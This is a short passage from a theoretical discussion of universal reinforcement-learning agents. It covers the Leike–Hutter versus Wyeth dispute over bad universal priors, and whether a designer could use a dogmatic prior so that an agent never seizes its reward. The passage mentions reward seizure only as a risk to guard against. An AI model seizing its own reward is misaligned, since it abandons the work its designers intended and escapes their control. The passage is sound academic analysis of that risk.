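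The remaining dispute is over worst cases. Leike and Hutter hold that one bad universal machine is enough to refute a claim about all of them. Wyeth calls their machines "aggressively bad choices" and sees no real obstacle to the theory, since a designer can choose a better one. To keep the agent from seizing its reward, a designer might even want a dogmatic prior under which any departure from honest work would lead to hell. But the designer would have to write honest work as a program that covers every situation, and the agent would do no better than that program as long as it expected a moderate reward from following it.
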